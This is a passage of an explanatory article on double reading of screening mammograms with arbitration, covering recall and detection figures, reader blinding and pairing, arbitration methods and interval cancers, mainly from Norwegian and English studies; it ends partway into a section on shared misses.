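# Double reading of screening mammograms with arbitration of disagreements

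## Breast screening and the reasons for a second reader

Breast cancer screening is the routine X-ray examination of women without symptoms to find tumours while they are small. The X-ray image is called a mammogram. A radiographer, who operates the machine, presses each breast flat and takes two images of it, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one from the side at a slant (the mediolateral oblique view), so a full examination has four images. Most European programmes invite women every two or three years, and England screens every three. BreastScreen Norway invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and 77% of those invited in 2024 attended, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026).

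A reader, someone trained to interpret mammograms, then examines the images alongside any from earlier rounds. Most readers are radiologists, though *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a study of 46 English centres, also lists specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. At this stage the reader decides only whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests, and does not make a diagnosis.

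In Norway a recalled woman visits a hospital breast clinic one to two weeks after screening. According to *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening*, the assessment there consists of a clinical examination, more images, ultrasound and, if doubt remains, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes cells or tissue with a needle or by surgery for laboratory analysis. Women with cancer go on to treatment, and the others return to ordinary screening.

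### Ten thousand women

One worked example can define all the usual measures. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, give the average rates for BreastScreen Norway's first 20 years. Two readers look at every mammogram. At those rates, out of 10,000 examinations, both readers see nothing suspicious in about 9,300. The readers discuss the other 700 or so at a consensus meeting and recall 380 women. Further tests find cancer in 59 of them. These are screen-detected cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed because the programme recalled the woman.

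Another 18 women have interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a screening round that did not find them and before the next round is due. Most of these women were never recalled, but about one of the 18 was recalled for tests and given the all-clear.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women whom the programme recalls | 380 / 10,000 | 3.8% |
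| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls | 59 / (59 + 18) | 77% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom it does not recall | 9,602 / 9,923 | 97% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 59 / 380 | 16% |
| Positive predictive value of a flag | Share of women discussed at consensus who have cancer | 59 / 700 | 8% |

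(The specificity line takes 77 women with cancer from 10,000, which leaves 9,923 without it. Of those, 321 had a needless recall. The one interval cancer that followed a recall counts as a miss, which makes no visible difference.)

Specificity is the figure most likely to mislead. A programme that recalled nobody would have a specificity of 100%. The 97% here corresponds to 321 false alarms for 59 cancers found, although it sounds close to perfect. When a disease is this rare, the positive predictive value is a better guide to what a recall means for the woman who gets one. About five in six recalled women do not have cancer.

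Measured sensitivity depends on how long women are followed after screening, because a shorter follow-up leaves fewer interval cancers in the denominator. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 87.6% for ordinary digital mammography in the United States, based on cancers diagnosed within 12 months. The Norwegian registry's figure of 77% includes cancers diagnosed within 24 months, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

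Neither figure includes next-round cancers, which are found at the following screening. Martiniussen and colleagues followed 392,677 women to their next round and found cancer in 0.51% of them, or about 51 in 10,000. Counting all of these cancers as misses would lower sensitivity in the example to 46%. That would understate the readers' sensitivity, since some of the tumours were invisible or did not exist two years earlier, but leaving them all out slightly overstates it, since some were visible.

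Norway's rates have changed only modestly since then. Hovda and colleagues report 2024 figures of 7.2% discussed, 3.2% recalled and 0.63% with a screen-detected cancer. Of every 10,000 women, that is 720 discussed, 320 recalled and 63 with cancer, which gives a positive predictive value of recall of about 20%.

### Why readers miss cancers and raise false alarms

Cancer is rare enough that a reader spends nearly all day looking at healthy breasts. English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the detection rate in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 mammograms would include about 44 cancers that screening will find, fewer than one a week. Readers also work fast, with a median time of 25 seconds per reading in Norway.

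The signs of cancer are often faint. A mammogram is a flat image of a three-dimensional breast, so overlapping layers of normal tissue can look like a tumour or hide one. Earlier images help a great deal, because a shadow that has not changed in years is less worrying than a new one. In Martiniussen and colleagues' study of 487,118 Norwegian women, readers recalled 7.0% of those attending for the first time and 2.3% of those screened before, although the rate of cancers found was only slightly higher in the first group (6.8 versus 5.9 per 1,000).

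Two competent readers will also disagree about the same images. Quinn and colleagues studied 401,682 English women whose mammograms two readers had judged without seeing each other's decisions. The readers agreed on about 96% of the women, mostly because so many of the mammograms were clearly normal. At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 of the women, and for 14,262 of them (53%) the other reader disagreed. Agreement was lower, at about 90%, among women who were found to have cancer at that screening, at the next one or in between.

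A missed cancer has time to grow. In the Norwegian data, the median invasive interval cancer measured 19 mm, compared with 13 mm for screen-detected cancers, and 39.5% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 22.1%. Reading errors explain only part of that gap, because fast-growing tumours are more likely to surface between rounds regardless of how well the mammograms are read. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which experts could see the cancer on the earlier mammogram in 20–25% of interval cancers, though it was easier to spot because they knew where it later appeared. That would be about four of the 18 in the example.

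False alarms cause a different kind of harm and affect many more women. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, lists medical costs, discomfort and anxiety, and warns that women may be less willing to return for later rounds after a false alarm. False alarms also take up specialists' time. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall.

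A reader who recalls more women misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* estimates this trade-off for the Netherlands, where radiologists judge 2.26% of examinations abnormal. For every 10,000 women screened, 100 fewer recalls would mean 6.5 fewer cancers detected, and 100 more recalls would mean perhaps 2.9 more. A second reader is meant to improve the trade-off by catching what the first reader overlooked without accepting every extra false alarm.

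### Two readers, and how good the evidence for them is

Two readers judge each mammogram, usually independently. If both call it normal (a concordant negative), the woman gets an all-clear and nobody looks at the images again until her next round. If one reader marks it as suspicious and the other as normal (a discordant reading), the case goes to arbitration, where the same two readers, a third reader or a panel review it and either recall the woman or dismiss the finding. If both mark it as suspicious, some programmes recall her directly, while others, including Norway's, discuss the case before deciding. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes double reading with an arbiter as the European standard.

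The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) suggest double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements, over single reading. The recommendation is conditional and based on evidence of moderate certainty, a weaker endorsement than one might expect for a practice that is nearly universal in Europe.

The panel pooled three studies covering 252,240 women and got a sensitivity of 83% (67–94%) for double reading and 75% (63–86%) for single reading, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. All three studies used X-ray film, which digital mammography has since replaced in most European programmes. In a larger set of seven cohort studies, with 593,318 mammograms, two readers found 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms and one reader found 460. Three of the seven also tracked interval cancers, which fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000 with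 double reading. In the 10,000-woman example, that would be about four more cancers found and five fewer interval cancers per round. The panel split almost evenly on whether to call the benefit small (ten votes) or moderate (nine), and noted that small gains per examination add up over a woman's many rounds. It found no estimates of the effect on deaths from breast cancer.

The evidence on false alarms is poor. The three accuracy studies suggest ten fewer per 1,000 women with double reading, while four cohort studies suggest about four more. The panel rated both results as low certainty. *ESR Essentials* states that double reading reduces recalls without reducing detection, a stronger claim than these results support. The effect probably depends on the readers' experience. The panel noted more benefit where readers have less experience, and more recalls and false positives where both already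 read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

Newer digital data are mixed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study from the south of the Netherlands, found that adding the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. For every 10,000 women, that is eight more cancers detected and 60 more recalls. About 13% of the extra recalls found a cancer, a little below the 16% for all recalls in the Norwegian example. The same article cites work by Posso and colleagues, who found similar detection rates with one reader and with two. Overall, the case for using a second reader to find more cancers is reasonably good, but the case for using one to avoid false alarms is weak unless arbitration works well.

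### One reader in the United States

In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The National Academies' *Saving Women's Lives* (2005) noted that the country does not require double reading, and money is a large part of why it has stayed uncommon. Susan Harvey, a radiologist at the University of Vermont whose department tried it, told CancerNetwork that most radiologists cannot bill for the second reading. Double reading 25,368 mammograms took a modest 375 extra hours a year, or 0.18 of a full-time post.

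American readers recall far more women than Norwegian readers do. Onega and colleagues found that ordinary digital mammography in the United States had a recall rate of 10.3% and detected 5.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version that reduces the problem of overlapping tissue, had a recall rate of 8.3% and detected 5.8 per 1,000. Per 10,000 examinations, American readers using ordinary mammography recalled 1,030 women and found 53 cancers, while Norway recalled 380 and found 59. The difference cannot all be credited to the second reader, because about a quarter of the American examinations were of women under 50 and the two countries differ in many other ways. Still, when one radiologist decides alone, that person's habits directly affect which women are recalled. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated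 in April 2026, only 71.5% of American radiologists had a recall rate for tomosynthesis within the range that experts consider acceptable.

In an editorial that Radiology Business quoted, Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee accept that many Americans consider double reading too costly, but argue that additional readers would benefit patients and prevent some of the harm from false alarms. In Canada, the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* concludes that the most realistic option with the country's resources is a second reading only for women whom the first reader is considering for recall. This can remove false alarms but cannot find a cancer that the first reader passed as normal.

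### Too few readers

Double reading requires twice as many readings from a profession that is short of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, up from 29% a year earlier. It forecasts a shortfall of 40% by 2030 on current trends. These figures cover all radiologists and exclude the radiographers who also read mammograms, so they are only a rough guide to staffing in screening. Breast radiology does not look better off, with 22% of its specialists forecast to retire.

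A screening programme needs people who read mammograms well and have time to do it, and the number of radiologists per head does not show whether it has them. The United Kingdom has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, the European Union 12.7 and Sweden 27. Yet *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes double reading as difficult to sustain because breast radiologists are scarce. Sweden also invites women aged 40 to 74, a much wider age range than Norway's.

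This is the main reason programmes have become interested in dropping one of the two human readings, or in giving it to an AI reader, software that independently classifies each examination as normal or abnormal. How much this would relieve radiologists depends on what other work they do. In Norway in 2024, 95 radiologists (70.7 full-time equivalents) double-read 247,122 examinations. Hovda and colleagues estimate that this reading took up 9% of the total workload at the breast centres, where the same radiologists also assess recalled women and see patients with symptoms.

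## Reading twice and settling the disagreements

A programme that reads every mammogram twice has to decide how to pair readers, whether the second reader may see the first reader's assessment, what each reader records, which cases go to arbitration and who makes the final decision in arbitration. The table shows how seven programmes handle these choices.

| Programme | What each reader records | What goes to review | Who settles it |
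|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A score from 1 to 5 for each breast | Any score of 2 or more | A consensus meeting, with arbitration if the readers cannot agree |
| Sweden (Stockholm) | Normal or suspicious | Any flag | A consensus meeting |
| England | Recall or not | Disagreements, and at some centres agreed recalls too | A third reader or a group |
| Scotland (North East) | Recall or not | Disagreements | A third reader |
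| Ireland (Dublin) | A category from R1 to R5 | Disagreements | A panel of three to five |
| Australia (Victoria) | Clear or recall, with a score from 3 to 5 for recalls | Disagreements | A third, highly experienced reader |
| Southern Netherlands, 2013–2015 | A BI-RADS category | Nothing, since one flag was enough for recall | Nobody |

### Assigning the readers

Programmes usually pair readers at random, provided that each reads enough mammograms. England's minimum of 5,000 a year is fairly low. The 13 Dutch radiologists in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* each read at least 10,000. *Researching recall rates*, from Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), gives an average of 20,000 for Irish radiologists. English radiographers with the right training do as well as radiologists in key areas of double reading, according to a press release that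 DOTmed reprinted.

In the Netherlands, the radiographer who takes the images also notes whether she would recall the woman, although she is not one of the readers. If she would but neither radiologist would, a supervising radiologist looks at the images again. In 99,013 examinations, this led to 22 extra recalls and detected six extra cancers, a slightly better yield than that of ordinary recalls.

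Less experienced readers disagree more often. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) describes a Scottish hospital service that double-reads the mammograms of women with symptoms. An experienced team disagreed on 0.7% of the mammograms, and a less experienced team some years later disagreed on 2.5%.

If both readers tire towards the end of a batch and read it in the same order, they will both be least accurate on the same women's mammograms. A randomised trial with almost 1.2 million women at 46 English centres tested whether the second reader should read the batch in a different order. According to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, readers improved over a batch of around 40 mammograms, recalling fewer women without finding fewer cancers, so there is little reason to change the order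 for the second reader.

Screening records are a poor guide to whether a programme could do better than random pairing, because each mammogram has only two readings. In *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a statistical model to 3.2 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. In the model, the chance that a reader flags a mammogram depends on how readily that reader flags mammograms in general and on how suspicious the case looks. They could then simulate any reader's verdict on any case and compare seven ways of pairing readers.

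Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates worked best. The number of healthy women flagged by at least one reader fell by 5.2% in the Swedish simulation, 4.2% in the English and 2.9% in the Norwegian, with no significant drop in cancers detected. Similar readers flag the same cases more often, so fewer cases are flagged in total and fewer reach arbitration. Suppose, for example, that two lenient readers each have a 60% chance of flagging a harmless shadow and two strict readers each have a 20% chance. If similar readers are paired, the chance of at least one flag is 84% for the lenient pair and 36% for the strict pair, or 60% on average. If each pair has one lenient and one strict reader, it is 68% for both.

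Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to cancers, since a second flag on the same cancer detects nothing new. Pairs of readers with similar sensitivity flagged 2% to 5% fewer cancers than random pairs. To avoid this loss, a coordinator would have to match readers on false alarms but not on sensitivity, which is difficult because readers who find more cancers tend to raise more false alarms.

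The gains from pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates are also small. In a Norwegian simulation, these pairs flagged 8.03% of healthy women and random pairs flagged 8.30%, a difference of 27 in 10,000. Pairing similar readers would give some women two strict readers and others two lenient ones. The simulation did not include arbitration, so it cannot show whether fewer women would be recalled needlessly. Random pairing seems a reasonable default.

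### Blinding the second reader

Blinding means hiding the first reader's verdict until the second reader has recorded their own. This was difficult with film and paper records, and *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes Dutch second readers who tried not to look at the first reader's verdict. Screening software now makes blinding easy. The English system shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, although the second reader can switch this off. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, only about a third of the 1,119,191 women had a blinded second reading.

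That study found that second readers were swayed by a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision that her mammogram was normal. Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% of the time when they could not. When the first reader had judged the mammogram normal, the second reader flagged about 2.3% whether or not they could see that decision. The influence on recalls matters because in England, a woman recalled by both readers usually goes straight to further tests, without the arbitration that might have dismissed her case.

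After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinded second readings and 4.16% of women with unblinded ones, a difference of 20 in 10,000. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without, and sensitivity was practically the same. Blinding may not be the only cause of the difference in recalls, because first readers, who had no earlier reading to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% versus 5.35%). However, the six centres that used both methods showed a similar reduction in recalls, so differences between centres are unlikely to be the full explanation.

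A Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues had a better design. Twelve radiologists alternated each month between blinded and non-blinded reading, covering 84,927 mammograms from 2009 to 2011. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. A third radiologist who did not know the outcomes later judged each disagreement, to estimate the effect of arbitration. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) gives the results, shown here per 10,000 women.

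| Reading method | Recalls | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, either flag leads to recall | 340 | 75 | 83% | 22% |
| Blinded, third reader settles disagreements | 220 | 68 | 76% | 31% |
| Non-blinded, either flag leads to recall | 280 | 66 | 76% | 23% |
| Non-blinded, third reader settles disagreements | 230 | 63 | 73% | 28% |

Without arbitration, blinding raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% and led to 60 more recalls per 10,000 women. Interval cancers were also rarer with blinding, at 1.5 per 1,000 women instead of 2.1. The readers disagreed far more often when they worked independently. Only one reader had flagged the mammogram in 57% of recalls with blinding, compared with 29% without it.

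With a third reader, the advantage in sensitivity shrinks to three percentage points, which could be due to chance. But blinded reading with a third reader matched the sensitivity of non-blinded reading without one, with 60 fewer recalls. One weakness is that the third reader's verdicts had no consequences for the women, and people may judge differently when their verdicts have consequences.

Some British services let the second reader choose whether to see the first reader's opinion. In the Scottish service described in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the second reader starts out blinded but can look up that opinion. Across 83,265 cases, second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with colleagues who had less. Junior readers may have been following senior ones, but this is an inference because the records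 do not show who looked up the first opinion.

Agreement between readers had no measurable link with cancer detection or recall, but the study had only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers, so it could easily have missed a link. Agreement did affect the arbiter's workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study suggests that newly qualified readers start as unblinded second readers so that they can learn. This may be good training, but it is a weaker check on the first reader.

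The European Commission guidelines recommend blinding only in research. I expect blinding in routine screening to do little harm in a programme with arbitration, and the English study recommends it outright.

### Verdicts and scores

Readers in England and Scotland simply record whether to recall the woman. Australian readers who want a recall also give a score of 3 (equivocal), 4 (suspicious) or 5 (malignant), according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. Norwegian readers score every breast as 1 (normal), 2 (probably benign), 3 (intermediate suspicion), 4 (probably malignant) or 5 (high suspicion).

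A programme that scores findings can treat a slight doubt differently from a strong suspicion. Hackney and colleagues describe a Norwegian rule under which the consensus meeting could not dismiss a finding scored 3 or higher unless the reader who gave the score agreed.

Klompenhouwer and colleagues used Dutch data to estimate the effect of such a distinction. Dutch readers use BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Category 0 means that a finding needs more tests and has roughly a 7% chance of being cancer, while categories 4 and 5 mean stronger suspicion. They estimated that, with blinded reading, sending only the disagreements over category 0 findings to a third reader would reduce recalls from 340 to 280 per 10,000 women and cancers found from 75 to 73. Sending every disagreement to the third reader would avoid twice as many recalls (120) but miss seven cancers instead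 of two.

A score does not show where the finding is. Two readers who both give a 3 may be worried about different spots, and in the Norwegian records from 1996 to 2005 this looked the same as real agreement. Readers would need to mark the location as well.

### Which cases go to arbitration

Norway and Sweden review even the cases that both readers have called suspicious, and Norwegian figures suggest that this is worthwhile. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 screenings, nearly all on film. Only one reader flagged the mammogram in 54,447 of them, and both did in 21,928. According to Hackney and colleagues, the consensus meetings dismissed 67% of the discordant cases and 18% of those both readers had flagged. In another study they cite, by Matcham and colleagues, the meetings dismissed 10.7% of agreed recalls.

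In Norway, also discussing the cases that both readers had flagged made the discussion list 40% longer and avoided 3,932 recalls. It took five or six of these extra discussions to avoid one recall, compared with one or two discussions of cases the readers disagreed on. If a discussion takes a few minutes and a recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, the extra discussions are still worthwhile. The risk is dismissing a cancer that both readers had noticed.

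Because the rule determines what happens after a flag, it probably also affects how readily readers raise one. If a single flag leads straight to recall, a reader with a slight doubt has to weigh it against the alarm a recall would cause, but if every flag is discussed first, the reader can leave that decision to the meeting. Norway's score of 2 encourages this by letting readers send a finding to discussion even if they think it is probably harmless. Under the usual English rule, by contrast, if both readers flag the same woman because of slight doubts, she is recalled without further review.

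The data fit this explanation only partly. In Gommers and colleagues' samples, the average Norwegian reader flagged 5.1% of women without cancer and the average English reader 4.1%, but Norway recalled a smaller share of women (3.0% versus 4.1%). Swedish readers, whose flags also all go to a consensus meeting, flagged only 3.5%. The Swedish women were younger and the countries differ in other ways, so the rule is not the only influence. A programme that changes its rule should still expect the number of flags to change, so it should not forecast its arbitration workload from old readings alone.

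### Discussion, third reader or panel

Hackney and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found none that compared the accuracy of a single third reader with that of a group. The indirect evidence is contradictory. In a Dutch experiment with test cases, consensus led to referral in 73.8% of cases, compared with 52.7% for arbitration. In British screening data from the 1990s, consensus led to fewer recalls, but arbitration found more cancers. The European Commission's panel saw no difference in accuracy between the methods. Because the evidence is so limited, a programme can reasonably choose between them on practical grounds.

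A third reader is the cheapest way to involve someone who hasn't already read the mammograms, but the result then depends heavily on that one person, who in Scotland also sees both earlier opinions. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) recommended at least two years' experience of breast screening, more than 5,000 mammograms a year and regular work in the clinics that assess recalled women, where arbitrators learn which kinds of findings turn out to be harmless. The government has since withdrawn the guidance, but its recommendations are sensible.

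Discussion between the two original readers needs no third person, and the one who flagged the finding can explain what they saw. However, the more senior or more forceful reader may win. Hackney and colleagues also mention groupthink, in which people change their judgement to match what they believe others want to hear. Having several people vote without talking is one way to avoid both problems. In a study by Wolf and colleagues, voting groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms as they grew. But this was a test with no real patients, and few programmes have readers to spare.

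Panels take the most staff time, though they are useful for training. English centres seem to prefer group decisions. Of the 46 centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 33 used a group of two or more and 13 used a third reader. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence for the common belief that groups miss fewer cancers.

A panel also needs a rule for its own disagreements. In *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) studied a three-radiologist panel that referred a woman if any member wanted to. The two original readers had disagreed about 332 of 65,779 women, and still disagreed about 183 after discussing them. The panel referred 89 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. Of the 94 it did not refer, three had cancer at the same site at their next screening two years later. Referring all 94 would have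 meant about 30 needless recalls for each extra cancer found.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes an Irish study of digital mammograms by Healy and colleagues. Radiologists at a Dublin centre disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings between 2010 and 2014. A panel of three to five radiologists, sometimes including the original readers, recalled 40% of the women whose readers had disagreed. These recalls accounted for 13.5% of all women who had further tests and 9.4% of all cancers. The article's total of 108 cancers must refer to the panel's recalls, because it is far too low for all 187,333 screenings.

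On those figures, about 11% of the women the panel recalled had cancer, and the panel spared nearly 1,500 others a recall. Radiology Business reports that eight interval cancers were missed. The true number may be higher because the centre's records of interval cancers were poor.

### What the second reader and the arbitrators add

Recalling every woman whom either reader flags gives the highest sensitivity two readers can achieve, because only one of them has to notice the cancer, but it also combines their false alarms. Arbitration removes many of those false alarms but also dismisses some cancers, and it cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

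The largest study of the whole process is *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which used a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration brought the recall rate down to 4.08%. The second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the centres found.

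For every 10,000 women, the second reader added 143 flags and about eight cancers, and arbitration removed 211 flags. The full process recalled 68 fewer women than following the first reader alone, and found about eight more cancers. This is the best evidence that double reading can reduce false alarms as well as find more cancers, if the arbitrators are strict enough.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the first reader, who gets no credit for any cancer that arbitration dismissed. A reader working alone might also behave differently from one who knows a colleague will check the same images. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which used data from the same trial, second readers flagged 9,343 of the 9,656 cancers found, while first readers flagged 8,783. About 9% of the cancers were flagged only by the second reader and about 3% only by the first. More experienced staff may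 have tended to read second. A programme that drops one reading could therefore miss more or fewer cancers than the headline figure suggests, depending on which reading it drops.

Spanish results are less favourable. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* followed 28,636 women and found 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading, a difference that could be due to chance. The recall rate rose from 4.6% to 4.8%, even though 5.6% of the mammograms went to consensus or arbitration. Using double reading only for women attending for the first time would have found 138 cancers, one more than single reading.

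A second reader finds fewer extra cancers than one might expect, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see and readers tend to miss the same ones. In Gommers and colleagues' data, the average English reader flagged 78% of cancers, including those that surfaced between screenings. If two such readers made their mistakes independently, they would flag 95% between them, but pairs actually flagged 83%. In Norway, individual readers flagged 70% and pairs flagged 82%, compared with the 91% expected if their mistakes were independent.

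In the Norwegian study of 5,611 screen-detected cancers, 23.6% had discordant readings, meaning only one of the two readers had flagged the mammogram. This share ranged from 16.9% to 28.6% between counties. After consensus, about 18,000 women with discordant readings were recalled, and 7% of them had cancer. Almost as many women were recalled after both readers flagged them, and 24% of those had cancer. A flag from one reader is much weaker evidence than a flag from both, but ignoring flags from only one reader would have meant missing 1,326 cancers.

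The consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 women, and 117 of them, about one in 345, had an interval cancer. These made up 6.5% of all interval cancers in the study. The Dutch panel's rate was much higher, at one cancer for every 31 dismissals, but the two studies counted different cancers. The Norwegian figure excludes cancers found at the next screening, which Martiniussen and colleagues later examined, while the Dutch figure includes only those. The Dutch readers also flagged so few women that their disagreements probably involved more suspicious findings.

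### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does not help her. Likely examples are small, slow-growing tumours and some cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. If a second reader mainly finds these, the higher detection rate overstates the benefit of double reading.

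The English study partly supports this objection. Of the cancers that only the second reader flagged, 30.5% were DCIS, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm rather than 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. In the Dutch study without arbitration, 59% of the second reader's extra invasive cancers and 40% of the first reader's were of the lowest grade, meaning that their cells looked most like normal ones. This may partly reflect which kinds of cancer readers overlook. In the Norwegian study, 24.9% of discordant cancers and 17.7% of those that both readers flagged showed up only as microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that are often the only sign of DCIS.

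But the difference in grade is modest. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* breaks down the English cancers by grade, counting DCIS and invasive disease together. Roughly 28% of the second reader's extra cancers were low-grade, and so might be harmless, compared with 21% of the first reader's. About 28% were high-grade, the most aggressive-looking kind, compared with 30% of the first reader's. A London audit by Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found no difference in tumour type, though it had only 57 discordant cancers.

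The extra cancers would also be small if the second reader were catching dangerous cancers early, so tumour characteristics cannot show whether they are harmless. Interval cancers are more informative because, by definition, they surface between screenings. The European Commission's pooled cohorts had 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading, which would be hard to explain if the extra cancers were all harmless, though those cohorts were mostly from the film era. Of the eight extra cancers per 10,000 women, some are probably overdiagnosed and others would probably have surfaced before the next screening, but the available data cannot show how many belong to each group.

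## Cancers missed when both readers agree

If both readers call a mammogram normal but the woman has cancer, the cancer is usually found when she develops a symptom or returns for her next screening.

### What happened to 487,118 Norwegian women

Martiniussen and colleagues give the fullest account of where the misses occur. They matched both readers' scores for 487,118 women screened in Norway between 2006 and 2017 to the breast cancers diagnosed over the next two years. For most of the women, they also had the result of the following screening.

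The two readers agreed that 437,096 mammograms (90%) were normal. One reader alone flagged 35,818, and both flagged 14,204. All the flagged mammograms, about 10% of the total, went to consensus meetings. The programme's usual share is 7%, and the difference is probably due in part to the 38% of women who were attending for the first time. After the meetings, 19,780 women were recalled and 30,242 were dismissed.

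| Result of the screening | Women | Interval cancers | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers called it normal | 437,096 | 735 | 1.7 | 1,650 |
| Flagged, then dismissed | 30,242 | 117 | 3.9 | 277 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 16,756 | 59 | 3.5 | 89 |
| Recalled, cancer found | 3,024 | – | – | – |

A woman's risk of interval cancer is lower when both readers call her mammogram negative than when the arbitration meeting dismisses her case. About one in 595 women with a concordant negative had an interval cancer, compared with one in 258 women whose cases were dismissed. After adjustment for age and for first or later attendance, the odds were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal. But 14 times as many women had concordant negatives, so they had 81% of the interval cancers, while women whose cases were dismissed had 13%. Arbitrators who never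 dismissed a cancer could have prevented at most 117 of the 911 interval cancers.

The finding that a reader flagged was not always the cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers that followed a false alarm. The programme had recalled the woman for the same finding in only 42.9% of those cases. Both readers may likewise have overlooked some of the 117 dismissed cancers.

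The pattern is similar in Britain. Martiniussen and colleagues cite a British study that found 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women after a negative reading and 6.1 to 7.7 per 1,000 after a dismissal. Both rates are higher than Norway's, as expected when women are screened every three years instead of every two.

Concordant negatives also accounted for 82% of next-round cancers. Of the 27,008 women whose discordant readings were dismissed at the meeting, 340, or one in 79, were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening, compared with about one in 183 women with concordant negatives. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting the dismissed women back after one year instead of two. In this cohort, that would have meant up to 27,008 extra mammograms for a chance of finding 340 cancers sooner. It would not have led to earlier detection of the 2,385 cancers in women whose mammograms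 both readers had marked negative.

Of the cancers that the programme detected at screening, 23% (697) had been flagged by only one of the two readers and so had come close to being missed. This share was slightly higher among returning women (25%) than among first-time attenders (20%). When only one reader flagged a mammogram, the meetings recalled a quarter of the women, and 7.9% of those recalled had cancer. When both readers flagged it, the meetings recalled 77%, and 21% of those had cancer. Both cancer rates are close to those in the older Norwegian records.

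The consequences of missing a cancer depend greatly on the tumour. The table gives the size, lymph node spread and grade of the invasive cancers in the cohort.

| Invasive cancers | Median size | Spread to lymph nodes | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected, flagged by both readers | 14 mm | 24% | 24% |
| Screen-detected, flagged by one reader | 11 mm | 16% | 13% |
| Interval, after a concordant negative | 19 mm | 40% | 41% |
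| Interval, after a dismissal | 20 mm | 42% | 50% |
| Next-round, after a concordant negative | 13 mm | 19% | 23% |

Interval cancers looked much the same whether the readers had seen nothing or the meeting had dismissed a finding, and the small differences could be due to chance. Cancers found at the next screening round resembled ordinary screen-detected ones. For these women, a two-year delay may have done little harm, or there may have been no tumour to find at the earlier screening. Interval cancers also grow faster, which explains part of the difference between them and the next-round cancers.

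### Do two readers miss the same cancers?

If readers made their mistakes independently, researchers could estimate how many cancers both missed from how many only one missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many they catch twice.

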